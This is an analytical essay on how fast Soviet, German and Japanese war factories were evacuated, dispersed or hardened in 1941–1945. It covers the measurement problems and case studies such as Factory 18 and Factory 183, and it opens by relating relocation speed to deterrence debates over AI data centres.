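# How fast factories were evacuated, dispersed and buried, 1941–1945, and what that suggests for AI data centres

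## Why relocation speed matters and how it is measured

Three states moved large parts of their war industry during the Second World War to keep it out of an enemy's reach. The Soviet Union sent factories east by rail in 1941 as the German army advanced. Germany from 1943, and Japan from 1944, split up aircraft plants within reach of Allied bombers, moving the work to smaller sites and putting some of it underground. Evacuation means moving a plant's machines, stocks and workers to a distant region. Dispersal means splitting its work among several smaller sites so that no single attack stops it, and hardening means protecting a site with rock, earth or concrete. A receiving site is the place a plant moves to, which in these years could be an existing factory, a half-built one, a tunnel or open ground.

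A state that puts a vital industry out of an enemy's reach gives up weapons now in order to have a factory later, so it needs to know how long the work will take and how much output it will lose in the meantime. The answers matter just as much to the attacker, who wants to know how long the targets will stay where they are.

Writers on AI policy care about relocation speed because of an argument about deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Large data centres are easy to find and damage, so a state that races for dominant AI has to expect sabotage from its rivals. This threat restrains states only while the sites stay exposed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if the leading projects became hard to sabotage, deterrence would rest on missiles alone, and a state might fire at a data centre that it wrongly believed held its rival's best system. Much therefore depends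 on breakout time, which is how long a state would need to move from openly exposed AI sites to hardened, hidden or scattered ones. Events in 2026 have made this less hypothetical. Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March and Ukrainian strikes on three Yandex sites in Russia in October. The Emirates are now revising their plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the new design as a network of smaller, hardened sites. *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (Cawley, 2026) reports that Russia may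 put data centres underground.

### Fleeing capture and fleeing bombs

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Soviet arms factories stood mostly in the exposed south and west, because expanding production at existing sites was always cheaper than starting again in the interior. Officials had talked about dispersing the factories but had done nothing. Harrison (1992) explains in *Barbarossa* that no one had prepared an evacuation either, because the idea of an invader on Soviet soil had become treasonous.

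The threat to German industry came from the air. British and American planners put the German aircraft industry at the top of their target list in June 1943, and the attacks on it culminated in the last week of February 1944. Air attacks on Japanese industry followed later that year.

A factory manager has to respond differently to the two threats. An invading army captures the plant and may use it for its own side's production. Even a slow and wasteful move is therefore better than staying, as long as the equipment leaves before the front line arrives. The new site also has to be very far away. Harrison describes a war economy that shifted hundreds of kilometres to the Urals and western Siberia, into regions short of workers, housing, food, transport links and electric power.

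After a bombing raid, the owner keeps whatever survives, and in 1943 and 1944 that was often a good deal. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), a postwar American study, reports that only about 20 percent of bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. Raids also damaged factory buildings far more than the machine tools inside them. A German manager could therefore repair the plant where it stood, move one workshop and keep the others running, or use slack capacity (plant and machines not in full use). The manager could not know whether the bombers would come back, so dispersal meant accepting a certain loss of output to guard against a danger that was only probable.

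### Five measures and an invented plant

Five measures make it possible to compare one move with another:

- Decision lag: the time between the first clear warning and the order to move.
- Time to first output: the time from the order until the new site delivers its first finished product.
- Time to recovery: the time from the order until output is back at its earlier rate.
- Lowest monthly output: the worst month during the move, as a share of the earlier rate.
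- Counterfactual loss: the output lost compared with an estimate of what the plant would have made without the move.

These measures are less precise than they sound. Decision lag depends on what counts as a clear warning. For the Soviet Union, the obvious choice is the day of the invasion, though the talk of dispersal shows that somebody had seen the problem earlier. Workers may finish the first product at a new site from parts they brought with them, in which case an early date means little. Monthly figures can lag production because an aircraft counts only when the air force accepts it after a test flight. The Bombing Survey thought that bad weather probably delayed the acceptance of some German fighters built in late 1943, so they were counted in later months. That would make the drop in output look larger than it was and the recovery sharper.

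A factory that moves can lose much more output than the time it takes to restart suggests. Suppose Plant A makes 100 aircraft engines a month and stops work for two months when it is ordered to move. The new site makes 20 engines in the third month, then 40, 60 and 80, and returns to 100 in the seventh. Time to first output is a little over two months, time to recovery is six months, and the lowest monthly output is zero. Plant A would have made 600 engines in those six months without the move, but it made 200. The counterfactual loss is therefore 400 engines, or four months of normal output.

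Plant B, which is the same size, moves one workshop at a time over a year and makes 70 engines a month throughout. Its time to recovery is twice as long, but it loses slightly fewer engines (360), and the air force receives some every month.

A buffer stock is a supply of parts stored in advance to keep assembly going during a move. In this example, Plant A supplies an aircraft works that fits 100 engines a month and has 300 in store when the move begins.

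| Month | Engines made by Plant A | Engines made by Plant B | Engines fitted at the works that Plant A supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| 3 | 20 | 70 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| 5 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| 6 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| 7 to 12, each month | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Total for the year | 800 | 840 | 1,100 |
| Shortfall against 1,200 | 400 | 360 | 100 |

Output at the aircraft works stays normal for three months and dips in the fourth, when Plant A is already recovering. An investigator with only the aircraft figures would date the disruption too late and estimate it at a quarter of its true size. With 400 engines in store, aircraft output would not dip, but the lost engine production would have emptied the store, so the next interruption would stop assembly at once.

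American bombers hit Schweinfurt, the centre of the German ball-bearing industry, in August 1943, and by September production there was at 35 percent of its earlier rate. The Bombing Survey nevertheless found no evidence of a measurable effect on essential war production. Manufacturers had drawn on large stocks, and designers had switched to other types of bearing where they could. So steady output of finished weapons is weak evidence that a move or a raid caused little disruption, because manufacturers may have been using stocks built up beforehand.

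Time to recovery also depends on how much output counts as recovery. The synthetic rubber plant at Huels, which its owners repaired on site, closed for a month after a raid in June 1943. It needed three months to get back to 72 percent of capacity and seven to reach full production, so the last 28 percent took longer than the first 72. Both figures are accurate, but three months makes the plant look resilient and seven makes it look fragile, so a recovery time is of little use without the level of output that goes with it.

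### What the plant would have made otherwise

Counterfactual loss is the hardest of the five to measure, because it requires an estimate of what the plant would otherwise have produced. The Bombing Survey's staff faced this problem early in 1945. The chairman's office told its field teams to start from German production plans, which it considered the most practical guide to what output would have been without the bombing (Gentile 2001, *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?*). It also warned them not to treat the gap between planned and actual output as the loss. Plans can be too optimistic, and factories miss them for many reasons other than bombing.

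Whether a move is worthwhile can depend on the baseline it is compared with. If an enemy army reaches Plant A's original site at the end of the second month, staying yields 200 engines before the plant is captured. Moving also yields 200 engines by the end of the sixth month, and every engine after that is a gain. If the threat is instead a bombing raid that halves output for six months while workers repair the damage, staying yields 300 engines in that time and moving yields 200. The move then loses 100 engines and is worthwhile only if the bombers return.

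The estimated loss also depends on how output was already changing. If Plant A had been expanding by 10 engines a month, it would have made 810 in the half-year, so the loss is 610 rather than 400. When it "recovers" in month seven, it is still 70 engines short of where it would have been. Ignoring the trend would likewise understate losses in Germany, where plans in the autumn of 1943 called for steadily rising fighter production. In the Soviet Union the error runs the other way. Coal and electricity supplies fell by a third between the first and second halves of 1941, and steel supplies by as much as half, so a tank factory that had stayed where it was would probably have slowed down too. Comparing an evacuated Soviet plant's output with its June 1941 level therefore overstates the loss caused by the move.

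The causes often cannot be separated. The Bombing Survey attributed part of the drop in German fighter deliveries in late 1943 to dispersal prompted by the raids, and another part, whose size it could not determine, to poor weather that reduced the number of acceptance flights.

### How far to trust the records

Nearly all the figures come from people who had a stake in them. The evacuation was one of the Soviet state's proudest wartime stories, and Soviet official numbers could be badly wrong for a long time. The clearest example is the count of war deaths, which officially stood at "more than 20 millions" until around 1990, when Harrison and others could cite a revised figure of 27 to 28 million. The Soviet plans of autumn 1941 are also a poor baseline, because planners went on issuing targets and supply schedules for factories that by then existed only on paper.

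Careful Western accounts need checking too. Harrison's article gives an average of 3,300 aircraft a month for the second half of 1941. A page later, it gives just over 2,200 a month for the third quarter and barely more than 1,000 for the fourth, an average of about 1,600. The 3,300 figure is presumably a slip.

Much of the evidence on Germany comes from Albert Speer, who had run armament production since early 1942. If anyone deserves credit for the recovery from bombing, he does. The Survey's directors questioned him for six days in late May 1945. George Ball, one of the directors, compared it to finding the page of answers after months of work on a puzzle. According to Gentile, John Kenneth Galbraith, who led the economic study, wrote that his early conclusions relied heavily on the judgment of German officials like Speer. Speer's numbers thus entered the Survey, which historians have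 often treated as a primary source.

Scherner and Streb (2016), in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, revised the German series for output and labour productivity and concluded that the famous surge under Speer was a statistical construct created by Speer and his statisticians. Budrass, Scherner and Streb, in *Demystifying the German "Armament Miracle" During World War II*, used a source that was harder to manipulate, the annual audits of seven firms that made up about half of the aircraft industry. They found that the changes behind the boom in aircraft production came before the war. That weakens Speer's claim to credit for the growth, but it doesn't establish how many aircraft a given factory delivered in a given month.

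Fighter deliveries peaked at 3,375 in September 1944, but only a minority of those planes ever appeared in combat, and the Survey's analysts could not work out where the rest had gone. They considered inflated production figures one possible explanation. In his interrogation (*BIOS 17, Item No. 28*), the German statistician Rolf Wagenführ said he thought the official numbers were correct where they were based on acceptances, and that anyone who found them too high should remember the heavy monthly losses. His answer is reasonable, but he was an official defending his own side's figures.

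The Survey assessed its own side's bombing. Gentile argues that it could never have been impartial, because the analysts adopted the American air force's theory of bombing as their framework and the air force, which wanted independence from the army, helped to shape the questions. Not everyone on the staff went along with this. A former member recalled in American Heritage's *Bombs Away* (2024) that the air force saw the findings as "deeply inimical to its mission" and that they came out only after "acrimonious discussion". Output lost to dispersal counts as a success for the bombers even when their bombs missed, so analysts had reason to estimate it high if they wanted to credit the bombers and low if they were sceptical.

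Soviet historians and Speer's officials both benefited from reporting short recovery times, so a restart time that rests on their word alone is best treated as the shortest it could have been.

The evidence also has gaps. Survey teams searched for German records in places as unlikely as barns and caves, but they had no access to targets in Russian-held territory. Germany had shifted some aircraft production eastward after the early raids, so plants that moved to escape bombing are among those the teams were least able to inspect. Japanese production records were scarcer, and the Survey's analysts there had to rely on what officials told them.

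## The Soviet evacuation of industry, June to December 1941

The Soviet government had no plan for moving its factories when Germany invaded, because planning for a retreat had come to be treated as treason. Military doctrine was to stop an attacker at the border and then fight on enemy soil. Officers who had argued that the army might have to give ground were imprisoned or executed as supposed Nazi conspirators in the purge of 1937–38. According to Edwards's *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943*, Stalin feared that such planning would encourage defeatism. He rejected a proposal by Vasily Pronin, a Moscow party official, to move about a million people out of the city.

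Officials had worked on evacuation rules after a war scare in 1927, and by 1941 most towns and workplaces had some kind of formal plan for switching to war production. But the Russian historian Mikhail Mukhin concludes that there was no single comprehensive plan, either for industry as a whole or for the arms factories, and that officials improvised the entire evacuation of 1941. Some searched Moscow's libraries for material on the evacuations of the First World War. It is still unclear how much the pre-war mobilisation plans helped. Potemkina and Klimanov (2020) call for more work on this question in their survey of recent Russian research, *Современная отечественная историография и перспективы изучения промышленной эвакуации периода Великой Отечественной войны*.

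The first orders nevertheless came quickly. On 23 June, the second day of the war, Stalin told the managers of the Kirov tank factory in Leningrad to look into moving to the Urals. On 24 June he ordered the country's main rolling mill for tank armour out of Mariupol, in southern Ukraine, and set up the Evacuation Council to move industry out of the war zone. Harrison (2009) argues in *Industry and the Economy* that these orders make sense only if Stalin was already insuring against a long war and a deep German advance.

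The decision to move those plants came one or two days after the invasion. For most of the arms industry, the delay was much longer. Mukhin finds that organisational errors delayed the mass evacuation of defence plants until October, at least fourteen weeks after the invasion. By then Kiev had fallen, Leningrad was under siege and German forces threatened Moscow. Harrison writes that the first wave began immediately, while *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance*, a policy brief on regional archives, dates the movement from July. These accounts are compatible if only a selected group of plants left early. In that case, dating the evacuation from June is accurate but makes the Soviet response look much faster than it was for the typical arms factory.

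The first wave ended in December 1941. A second, smaller one followed in the summer and autumn of 1942, when the Germans advanced towards Stalingrad. According to Harrison, almost half the factories went to the Urals. Most of the others ended up along the Volga, in western Siberia, or further south in Kazakhstan and Central Asia.

### From the order to the restart

The Evacuation Council, a commission attached to the government, worked from June to December 1941. Its leading figures were Nikolai Shvernik, Aleksei Kosygin and Lazar Kaganovich, who ran the railways. According to Harrison, who draws partly on Sanford Lieberman's research, they acted on their own initiative and took little notice of the official planning system.

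An evacuation order could come from the Council or from the State Defence Committee, the war cabinet that Stalin formed on 30 June. Both worked with the people's commissariats, the ministries that ran each branch of industry. The Council and its sister bodies also sent representatives with special powers to the districts losing and receiving factories, to support local officials and managers. In practice, Edwards writes, some orders arrived too late and some officials fled instead of managing the evacuation. Elsewhere, local organisations moved plant out just ahead of the German army without waiting for Moscow.

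Managers then had to decide when to stop production. A factory that closed early lost weeks of output when the army desperately needed weapons, but one that closed late could lose everything. Wagons were scarce, and so were workers to dismantle the factories and load the equipment. Stalin ordered the destruction of any installations and stocks that could not be moved.

Harrison puts the evacuation traffic at a million railway wagonloads. A rough calculation suggests that volume was not the main difficulty. Harrison (1994), in *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II*, quotes an official report that daily rail shipments had fallen to 36,000–37,000 wagonloads by early 1942, a third of the pre-war figure, which must therefore have been about 110,000. Even if all million evacuation loads moved between the invasion and the end of December, they averaged about 5,200 a day, or 5 percent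 of pre-war traffic and 14 percent of the reduced traffic of early 1942.

The time each wagon spent away probably hurt more. If an evacuation wagon was gone for ten days, counting the empty return, about 52,000 wagons would have been tied up at once. If it was gone for thirty days, because the destination was in Siberia or because nobody was ready to unload it, about 156,000 would have been. The ten and thirty days are only illustrations, and traffic was surely heavier in October than in July. The choice of receiving site therefore directly affected how many other factories could leave. According to Harrison, if a factory went too far east, its wagons could not get back in time for the next load, but if it stopped too soon, the front caught up with it.

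Troop and supply trains competed with evacuation trains for the same railways. A wagon could in principle carry military supplies west and machinery back east, but the front kept moving, and the eastbound trains headed for places that were either unknown or completely unprepared. *Вопросы эффективности работы Наркомата путей сообщения СССР* (Raizman, 2026) uses archival documents to trace a crisis in army and evacuation traffic in the second half of 1941.

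Evacuated factories took anywhere from under two months to more than a year to produce their first output. The Kharkov tractor factory, which left in October 1941, was delivering tanks again after seven weeks, and people tend to remember that case. Other factories that left in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers. Some of the stories are also hard to check. Vasily Emelyanov, a defence industry manager, recalled in a Soviet memoir collection that a crew at Chelyabinsk, sleeping and eating beside the job, set up a heavy press within a fortnight, when the peacetime norm was four to six months. His account may well be accurate, but it describes a single machine that was a top national priority and was set on a foundation others had already poured.

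### Workers and evacuees

Some plants stood idle for a year because they lacked workers, and the move itself was partly to blame. Machinery was much easier to move by rail than a skilled workforce, and in 1941 the Soviet Union lost much of the skilled labour of its southern and western regions in combat or to German occupation. In the first months of 1942 the aircraft commissariat had 215,000 unfilled jobs, equal to about a quarter of its workforce in September 1943. The commissariats for shipbuilding, tanks, armament and ammunition had another 150,000 vacancies between them.

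The state filled these jobs largely by compulsion. Of the 853,000 people who joined the defence industry commissariats in 1942, a third were conscripted civilians without jobs, and about a fifth came from training agencies. The security police supplied 68,000 more from the labour camps and penal settlements. The war cabinet also had forced labour colonies built beside a number of industrial sites. These held 225,000 prisoners, who typically worked in construction, mining and logging. One in five prisoners in the labour camp system died in 1942. From 26 December 1941 defence workers were under something close to military discipline, and about 200,000 a year went before tribunals for leaving their jobs without permission.

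Estimates of the number of civilian evacuees range from 17 to 25 million. According to Edwards, people who travelled with a factory received larger rations, better housing and better medical care than those who did not. The others, mostly women, children and old people, travelled in crowded wagons with little food or water, and often waited in railway stations for days or weeks until someone assigned them a place to live. The rules allowed each family member to bring no more than 40 kilograms of belongings.

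Even the workers who were treated better than others lived in harsh conditions. Average industrial hours rose from 48 a week before the war to 54 or 55 in 1942. Harrison explains that almost nobody except soldiers and workers in the most dangerous jobs could survive on rations alone, so big factories started their own farms and households grew vegetables. Many evacuees died of malnutrition and exposure, and epidemics spread from them into the receiving regions and lasted for years.

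Harrison thinks it likely that at least 2,000 civilians a day died prematurely in 1942, a disproportionate number of them camp prisoners or people trapped in Leningrad. Evacuees account for an unknown share of the rest. Any estimate of their death rate would be very rough, because the number of evacuees is itself uncertain by 8 million. An assessment of the evacuation's harm that counts only lost weapons omits these deaths.

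### How many factories moved

Sources differ on how many enterprises the Soviet Union evacuated. Mukhin counts 1,350 large defence enterprises moved east in the second half of 1941. Edwards counts 1,523 large enterprises over 1941 and 1942 and describes them as involved in defence production. Harrison counts more than 1,500 enterprises in the first wave alone. Russian histories also give a figure of about 2,590, which includes smaller enterprises as well as the 1,523 large ones.

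The simplest way to reconcile the numbers is to assume that 1,523 covers large enterprises of every kind. About 170 of them would then be plants outside the defence industry, and the remaining 1,070 or so in the highest total would be small and medium enterprises. This works only if "large" means the same thing in every count, which is doubtful. Potemkina and Klimanov, who compare national figures with regional studies of the Urals, Siberia and the Volga, treat the counts as still under debate.

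None of these totals measures industrial capacity well. A count of enterprises gives a giant tank works the same weight as a plant with a few hundred workers, and it can include a factory that evacuated only a third of its machines. Harrison's rough estimate that the evacuation involved up to one eighth of all Soviet industrial assets is more useful, although "involved" is vague and "up to" makes the figure an upper limit.

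Historians have no settled figure for how much equipment never reached a working factory. Some was left behind for the Germans or for Soviet demolition crews, some disappeared on the way, and some arrived and stood unused. As late as 2020, Potemkina and Klimanov listed the share of equipment lost, and the reasons for the losses, among the subjects that still needed study. The totals above count factories that left, so they are an upper limit on the number that the evacuation saved.

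### What happened to output

Arms production rose sharply before it fell. In the third quarter of 1941 Soviet factories made two to three times as many of most kinds of munitions as in the first quarter, because managers used spare capacity, lengthened the working day and switched civilian plants to war work. Total industrial output began to decline in September, and by the end of the year it was half the pre-war level. Production of rolled nonferrous metal, cable and ball bearings had almost stopped.

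The quarterly figures that Harrison collected from the archives show how differently the various weapons fared. All are monthly averages.

| Quarter | Small arms (thousands) | Cartridges (millions) | Guns | Shells, bombs and mortar shells (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941, 2nd | 179 | 346 | 2,020 | 5.3 |
| 1941, 3rd | 347 | 510 | 4,605 | 9.9 |
| 1941, 4th | 291 | 284 | 5,644 | 8.7 |
| 1942, 1st | 370 | 243 | 7,990 | 6.3 |
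| 1942, 2nd | 443 | 333 | 9,889 | 8.7 |
| 1942, 3rd | 501 | 395 | 12,781 | 13.7 |
| 1942, 4th | 472 | 400 | 12,037 | 14.7 |

Gun output kept rising through the winter of 1941–42 and slipped only in the last quarter of 1942. Output of small arms, aircraft and the heavier tanks fell in the last quarter of 1941 and began to rise again in the next. Ammunition output reached its lowest point later, in early 1942, when factories made fewer than half as many cartridges as in the previous summer. In the first ten days of January, shell production was at 20–30 percent of plan. A likely reason is that ammunition depends on bulk supplies of metal and chemicals, so a cartridge works that had moved safely to the Urals could still lack brass.

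By the third quarter of 1942, cartridge output had returned to its level in the last quarter before the invasion, but it had not regained its summer 1941 peak by the end of that year, so the recovery time depends heavily on the baseline.

Civilian industry did far worse. Harrison's *Total output and the productivity of labour in Soviet industry, 1940-1945* (1989) reconstructs the annual figures, shown here beside the official Soviet index (1940 = 100).

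| Year | Munitions | Civilian industry | All industry, Harrison | All industry, official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 159 | 85 | 97 | 98 |
| 1942 | 317 | 46 | 89 | 77 |
| 1943 | 393 | 50 | 106 | 90 |
| 1944 | 435 | 59 | 120 | 104 |

Total industrial output had fallen by either 11 or 23 percent by 1942, depending on the index. Most of the gap between the indexes comes from munitions. *The volume of Soviet munitions output, 1937-1944* (Harrison 1989) found that the official munitions series moved almost exactly in step with the defence commissariat's spending on weapons at current prices. Those prices fell as factories switched to mass production, and in 1942 they were about 72 percent of their 1940 level. If a factory doubled its output of rifles while the price fell by 28 percent, spending would rise by 44 percent, and the official series would show output growing by only that much.

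Harrison's total for all industry is also fragile, as he points out himself, because it depends heavily on the weight given to munitions. He gives munitions 16.1 percent and civilian industry 83.9 percent, and the two moved in opposite directions. With a munitions weight of 12 percent, the 1942 figure would be 78, and with 20 percent it would be 100, meaning no loss. The halving of civilian output does not depend on this weighting, so it is the safer figure to use.

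In some branches of industry, output fell much further than the average. Output of building materials in 1942 was 26 percent of its 1940 level, even though evacuated factories needed walls, floors and workers' housing that year. Civilian engineering output, which includes machine tools, fell to about a quarter of its 1940 level.

The Soviet economy shrank by at least two-fifths between 1940 and 1942, while the defence industry's share of rolled steel rose from 13 to 49 percent and its share of transport services from 11 to 44 percent. Harrison concludes that by 1942 the country had mobilised too much, and that saving and expanding the defence industry had made things worse for the rest of the economy.

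### What evacuation cost and what occupation took

Most of this loss would have happened even if no factory had moved. The working population, including soldiers, fell by 37 percent, from 87 million in 1940 to 55 million in 1942, which is nearly as large as the fall in national product. Evacuation cannot explain the loss of workers. Germany had captured the land where many of them lived, along with the best farmland and much of the coal and steel.

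Harrison's estimate of the assets moved gives a rough upper limit on the output lost directly to the stoppage. If the evacuation took one eighth of industrial assets out of use for a full year, and those assets had produced one eighth of industry's 1940 net output of 76 billion roubles (at 1937 prices), the loss would be 9.5 billion. Many plants restarted well within a year, so the true direct loss was probably a good deal smaller. By comparison, the annual output of civilian industry alone fell by nearly 35 billion roubles between 1940 and 1942.

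This estimate may be too low because arms factories may have produced more than average per rouble of assets. More importantly, it leaves out the indirect damage. An evacuated components plant could stop assembly lines hundreds of kilometres away. The near-disappearance of ball bearings at the end of 1941 may be an example, although the capture of plants would have had the same effect. The move also used transport and building work that civilian industry needed. The arriving factories put new demands on regions already short of almost everything, and Harrison writes that this plunged the interior into crisis. The indirect damage was probably greater than the damage from the stoppage itself, but nobody has measured it separately.

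A factory in a city that fell also lost much less output by moving, since it lost only what it could have made between its closing and the city's capture. Moscow never fell, so the plants that left it in the autumn of 1941, including the Stalin car works, lost production that they could in hindsight have continued, though under bombing and with the front close by. No one could have known that in October 1941, and sending them away was a reasonable precaution. But a national figure for the losses from evacuation combines moves that saved a factory with moves that turned out to be unnecessary.

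### How much the evacuated plants contributed

Soviet commanders and most Russian historians regard the evacuation as decisive. Marshal Zhukov ranked it with the greatest battles of the war. Mukhin accepts that it significantly reduced arms production in late 1941 and early 1942, but is certain the Soviet Union could not have won without it. Ermolov (2010) is less admiring. In the subtitle of *Эвакуация предприятий советской танковой промышленности в 1941 г*, he asks whether the tank industry's evacuation was a unique historical phenomenon or a large-scale failure.

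The growing share of industry in the east does not by itself show how important the evacuation was. The share of aircraft factories' capacity east of the Urals, for example, rose from 7 percent in 1940 to 77 percent in 1942. But the eastern share rises whenever western plants stop working, whether their machines are moved east or captured by Germany.

By 1942 Soviet munitions output was a little over three times the 1940 level. Harrison estimates that the munitions workforce grew from 2.1 to 3.4 million and that output per worker roughly doubled. He calls the productivity figure an upper bound and derives the workforce from it, so the split is approximate. Returning every evacuated plant to its old rate of production could at most have restored output to its pre-war level. Tripling it required longer hours, more workers, the conversion of civilian factories and the change from small batches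 to mass production, which the government had forced on the arms industry in the 1930s.

The evacuated machines still mattered, since many of the new workers used them and many ran for the longer shifts. The east already had coal and metal, and the Urals and western Siberia had gone through an industrial revolution in the 1930s. But the east didn't have enough specialised arms plant, most of which had stood in the west and south. Tank production needed both evacuated presses and eastern steel. Because losing either would have stopped production, a historian can credit all of the output to the evacuation or all of it to the eastern base, and the two claims will add up to far more than 100 percent.

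Some also claim that the move started before the invasion. The American military attaché reported significant transfers of machines and skilled men from the Moscow area to the east in late 1940 and early 1941, and some think production grew too fast in early 1942 for factories that had only just arrived. If the move did start early, the published restart times would be too short, because some of the work would have been done in peacetime. The attaché's report is worth taking seriously, but the growth in output is weak evidence of an early start. Longer hours and converted civilian plants could have produced the same growth, and gun production was rising through the worst months of the evacuation.

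Settling the question would require records from individual plants showing which machines arrived, when they ran again, and what the receiving site had made before. Potemkina and Klimanov credit regional historians with the most progress on this, including on how efficiently the evacuated equipment worked once installed.

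## Soviet aircraft and tank factories, plant by plant

For a few large factories, enough dates survive to trace the move from the evacuation order to the first finished machine and beyond. The two best-documented plants, one for aircraft and one for tanks, delivered their first machines ten to fourteen weeks after the order, using parts made at their old sites. Regaining the old rate of production took months longer.

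### Aircraft Factory 18, from Voronezh to Kuibyshev

Factory 18 in Voronezh, in southern Russia, built the Il-2, an armoured aircraft for attacking tanks and troops. After other plants had been evacuated or had fallen to the Germans, it was the only factory making the Il-2 until early 1942, according to Tessitori's *Ilyushin Il-2 single-seaters with ShVAK guns*. Any break in its work therefore interrupted the whole country's supply of Il-2s.

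The fullest account of the move is Military Review's *Ode to plant number 18*, a popular history whose title dates the restart to December 1942, a year too late. The order reached Voronezh in early October 1941. Managers planned to keep assembling aircraft there while the rest of the factory left in the sequence it was needed. Designers and technologists went first with the drawings, followed by the workshops that prepared production, and the main assembly shop and flight-test station left last. Building an Il-2 from raw metal took a long time, so the early trains also carried crates of Voronezh parts to let the new site begin with assembly.

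The first train left on 11 October. Workers finished the last Voronezh aircraft in early November, and a test pilot flew the first one built in Kuibyshev on 10 December. The last train arrived at the end of December. Military Review puts the interruption at 35 days, which is correct for the factory, but front-line regiments received no new Il-2s from it for at least nine weeks. The Kuibyshev airfield was not ready, so workers took apart the 29 aircraft built in December and sent them to Moscow by train on 29 December. Reassembling, testing and handing them over took another eight days.

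Stalin had lost patience by 23 December, when he telegraphed the director, Shenkman, that the army needed the aircraft "as air, as bread". Shenkman replied with a schedule of three aircraft a day at the end of December, four from 5 January, six from 19 January and seven from 26 January. He blamed the delay on unfinished buildings and a lack of heat, compressed air, oxygen and housing.

Shenkman's schedule allows a rough estimate of when production recovered. The tables in Kostyrchenko's *The Aviation Industry of the USSR*, a history based on the industry's archives, give 1,510 Il-2s from Factory 18 in 1941. The factory built about 1,480 of them in Voronezh over roughly nine months, an average of about 165 a month. The seven a day in Shenkman's schedule is about 210 a month, so if he kept his promise, the factory passed its Voronezh average in late January, a little under four months after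 the order. Il-2 production had begun only in February 1941 and was probably well above its average by the autumn, so the factory probably took somewhat longer to return to the rate it had reached before the move. Measured against 165 a month, and assuming the factory met the promised January rates, it lost about 290 aircraft to the move, less than two months' production. The loss would be larger measured against the autumn rate.

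The factory recovered and averaged nearly 330 Il-2s a month in 1942. Popular writers still exaggerate its importance. VVS Air War, a website on Soviet aviation, credits it with 75 percent of all Il-2s, but Kostyrchenko's tables give it 15,099 out of 36,163, or 42 percent.

### Aircraft Factory 23, from Leningrad to Novosibirsk

Factory 23 started to leave Leningrad on 9 July, eleven days before the government ordered 11 aircraft factories in the west to move at once. It had more than 7,000 workers, and 3,576 of them went to Novosibirsk, where they joined Factory 153, a former mining-equipment works that had built fighters since its conversion in 1938. VVS Air War dates the merged plant's first LaGG-3 fighters to the summer of 1941, which would be within weeks of the move.

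This looks like the fastest restart of all, but it is hard to call it a restart, because Factory 23 had barely begun making the LaGG-3 and had no earlier rate to regain. According to Kostyrchenko's tables, Leningrad made only 65 LaGG-3s in 1941. Novosibirsk made 265 by the end of that year, though nobody has worked out how many of those the existing factory could have built with the drawings alone, without the Leningrad machines. Novosibirsk built only 65 more in 1942 because it had switched to another fighter, the Yak-7, and made 2,211 of those.

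### Tank Factory 183, from Kharkov to Nizhny Tagil

Factory 183, the Kharkov locomotive works, was the largest producer of the T-34 medium tank. The State Defence Committee ordered it to move on 12 September, 82 days after the invasion. Soviet commanders had hoped to hold the Dnieper, and according to Ermolov, who worked from declassified documents, the order came only when defeat at Kiev was certain.

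The plan was to move half of the factory's machines and workers by 10 November, and the rest only when the first half was producing in the Urals. Kharkov would meanwhile go on building at least seven tanks a day. The orders specified 3,000 railway wagons, two extra steel furnaces at Nizhny Tagil and new wooden houses for 40,000 people. Ermolov admires the planning but thinks it had become unrealistic. On 4 October the Committee abandoned the two-stage plan, and three days later the tank commissar, Vyacheslav Malyshev, gave the factory until 15 October to send everything. German troops entered Kharkov on 25 October.

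Memorial Pobeda 79's *Tagilskie tanki*, a Russian commemorative page, reports that the first train left on 19 September and that 43 had left by mid-October. Workers at Nizhny Tagil completed their first tank on 18 December and had finished 25 by the end of the year, all from Kharkov parts. www1.ru (2026) also reports 25 tanks built from Kharkov parts. The first tank was completed 97 days after the order and about a month after the Committee's target of 15 November.

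These dates cast doubt on the seven-week restart usually credited to the Kharkov tractor factory. According to Ermolov, the government broke up the tractor factory and divided its machines among five other plants, because the factory had no tradition of building tanks. The story fits Factory 183 better. Factory 183 took roughly eight weeks to produce a tank, counting from its last trains in about the third week of October, or almost fourteen counting from the order.

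Twenty-five tanks were about 5% of the roughly 540 the factory would have made between mid-October and the end of December at seven a day, the rate Kharkov was supposed to keep up during the move. An order of 27 December, translated in Tank Archives' *Order of the People's Commissariat of Defense #80-Mss* (2019), required 430 T-34s from the factory in January, starting at ten a day, although it had just averaged fewer than two. According to Military Review's *T-34*, the factory missed its plan for the first three months of 1942.

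Nizhny Tagil probably recovered in April or May 1942, seven or eight months after the order. Tank Archives' *Table of arrivals of tanks at the front lines in 1941* (2022), which covers 1942 despite its title, lists 206 T-34s reaching the front in January, 338 in March, 702 in April and 1,003 in May. These figures include tanks from Stalingrad and Gorky, so they are only indirect evidence about Nizhny Tagil.

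### The Leningrad and Kharkov works at Chelyabinsk

The Kirov works in Leningrad built the KV heavy tank. On 5 July the Committee ordered the works' diesel-engine shop to evacuate, and on 26 August it ordered out the tank shops. The earlier order helped the diesel shop greatly. By 23 July the shop had sent 16 trains with 1,022 machines, a thousand tonnes of materials and part-finished goods, 3,260 workers and about 6,000 of their relatives. Each section's equipment travelled on a single train, and everything had reached Sverdlovsk by 15 August. Ermolov considers this the most successful evacuation in the tank industry. Even so, the new engine plant made only 204 diesels in 1941 against a plan of 500.

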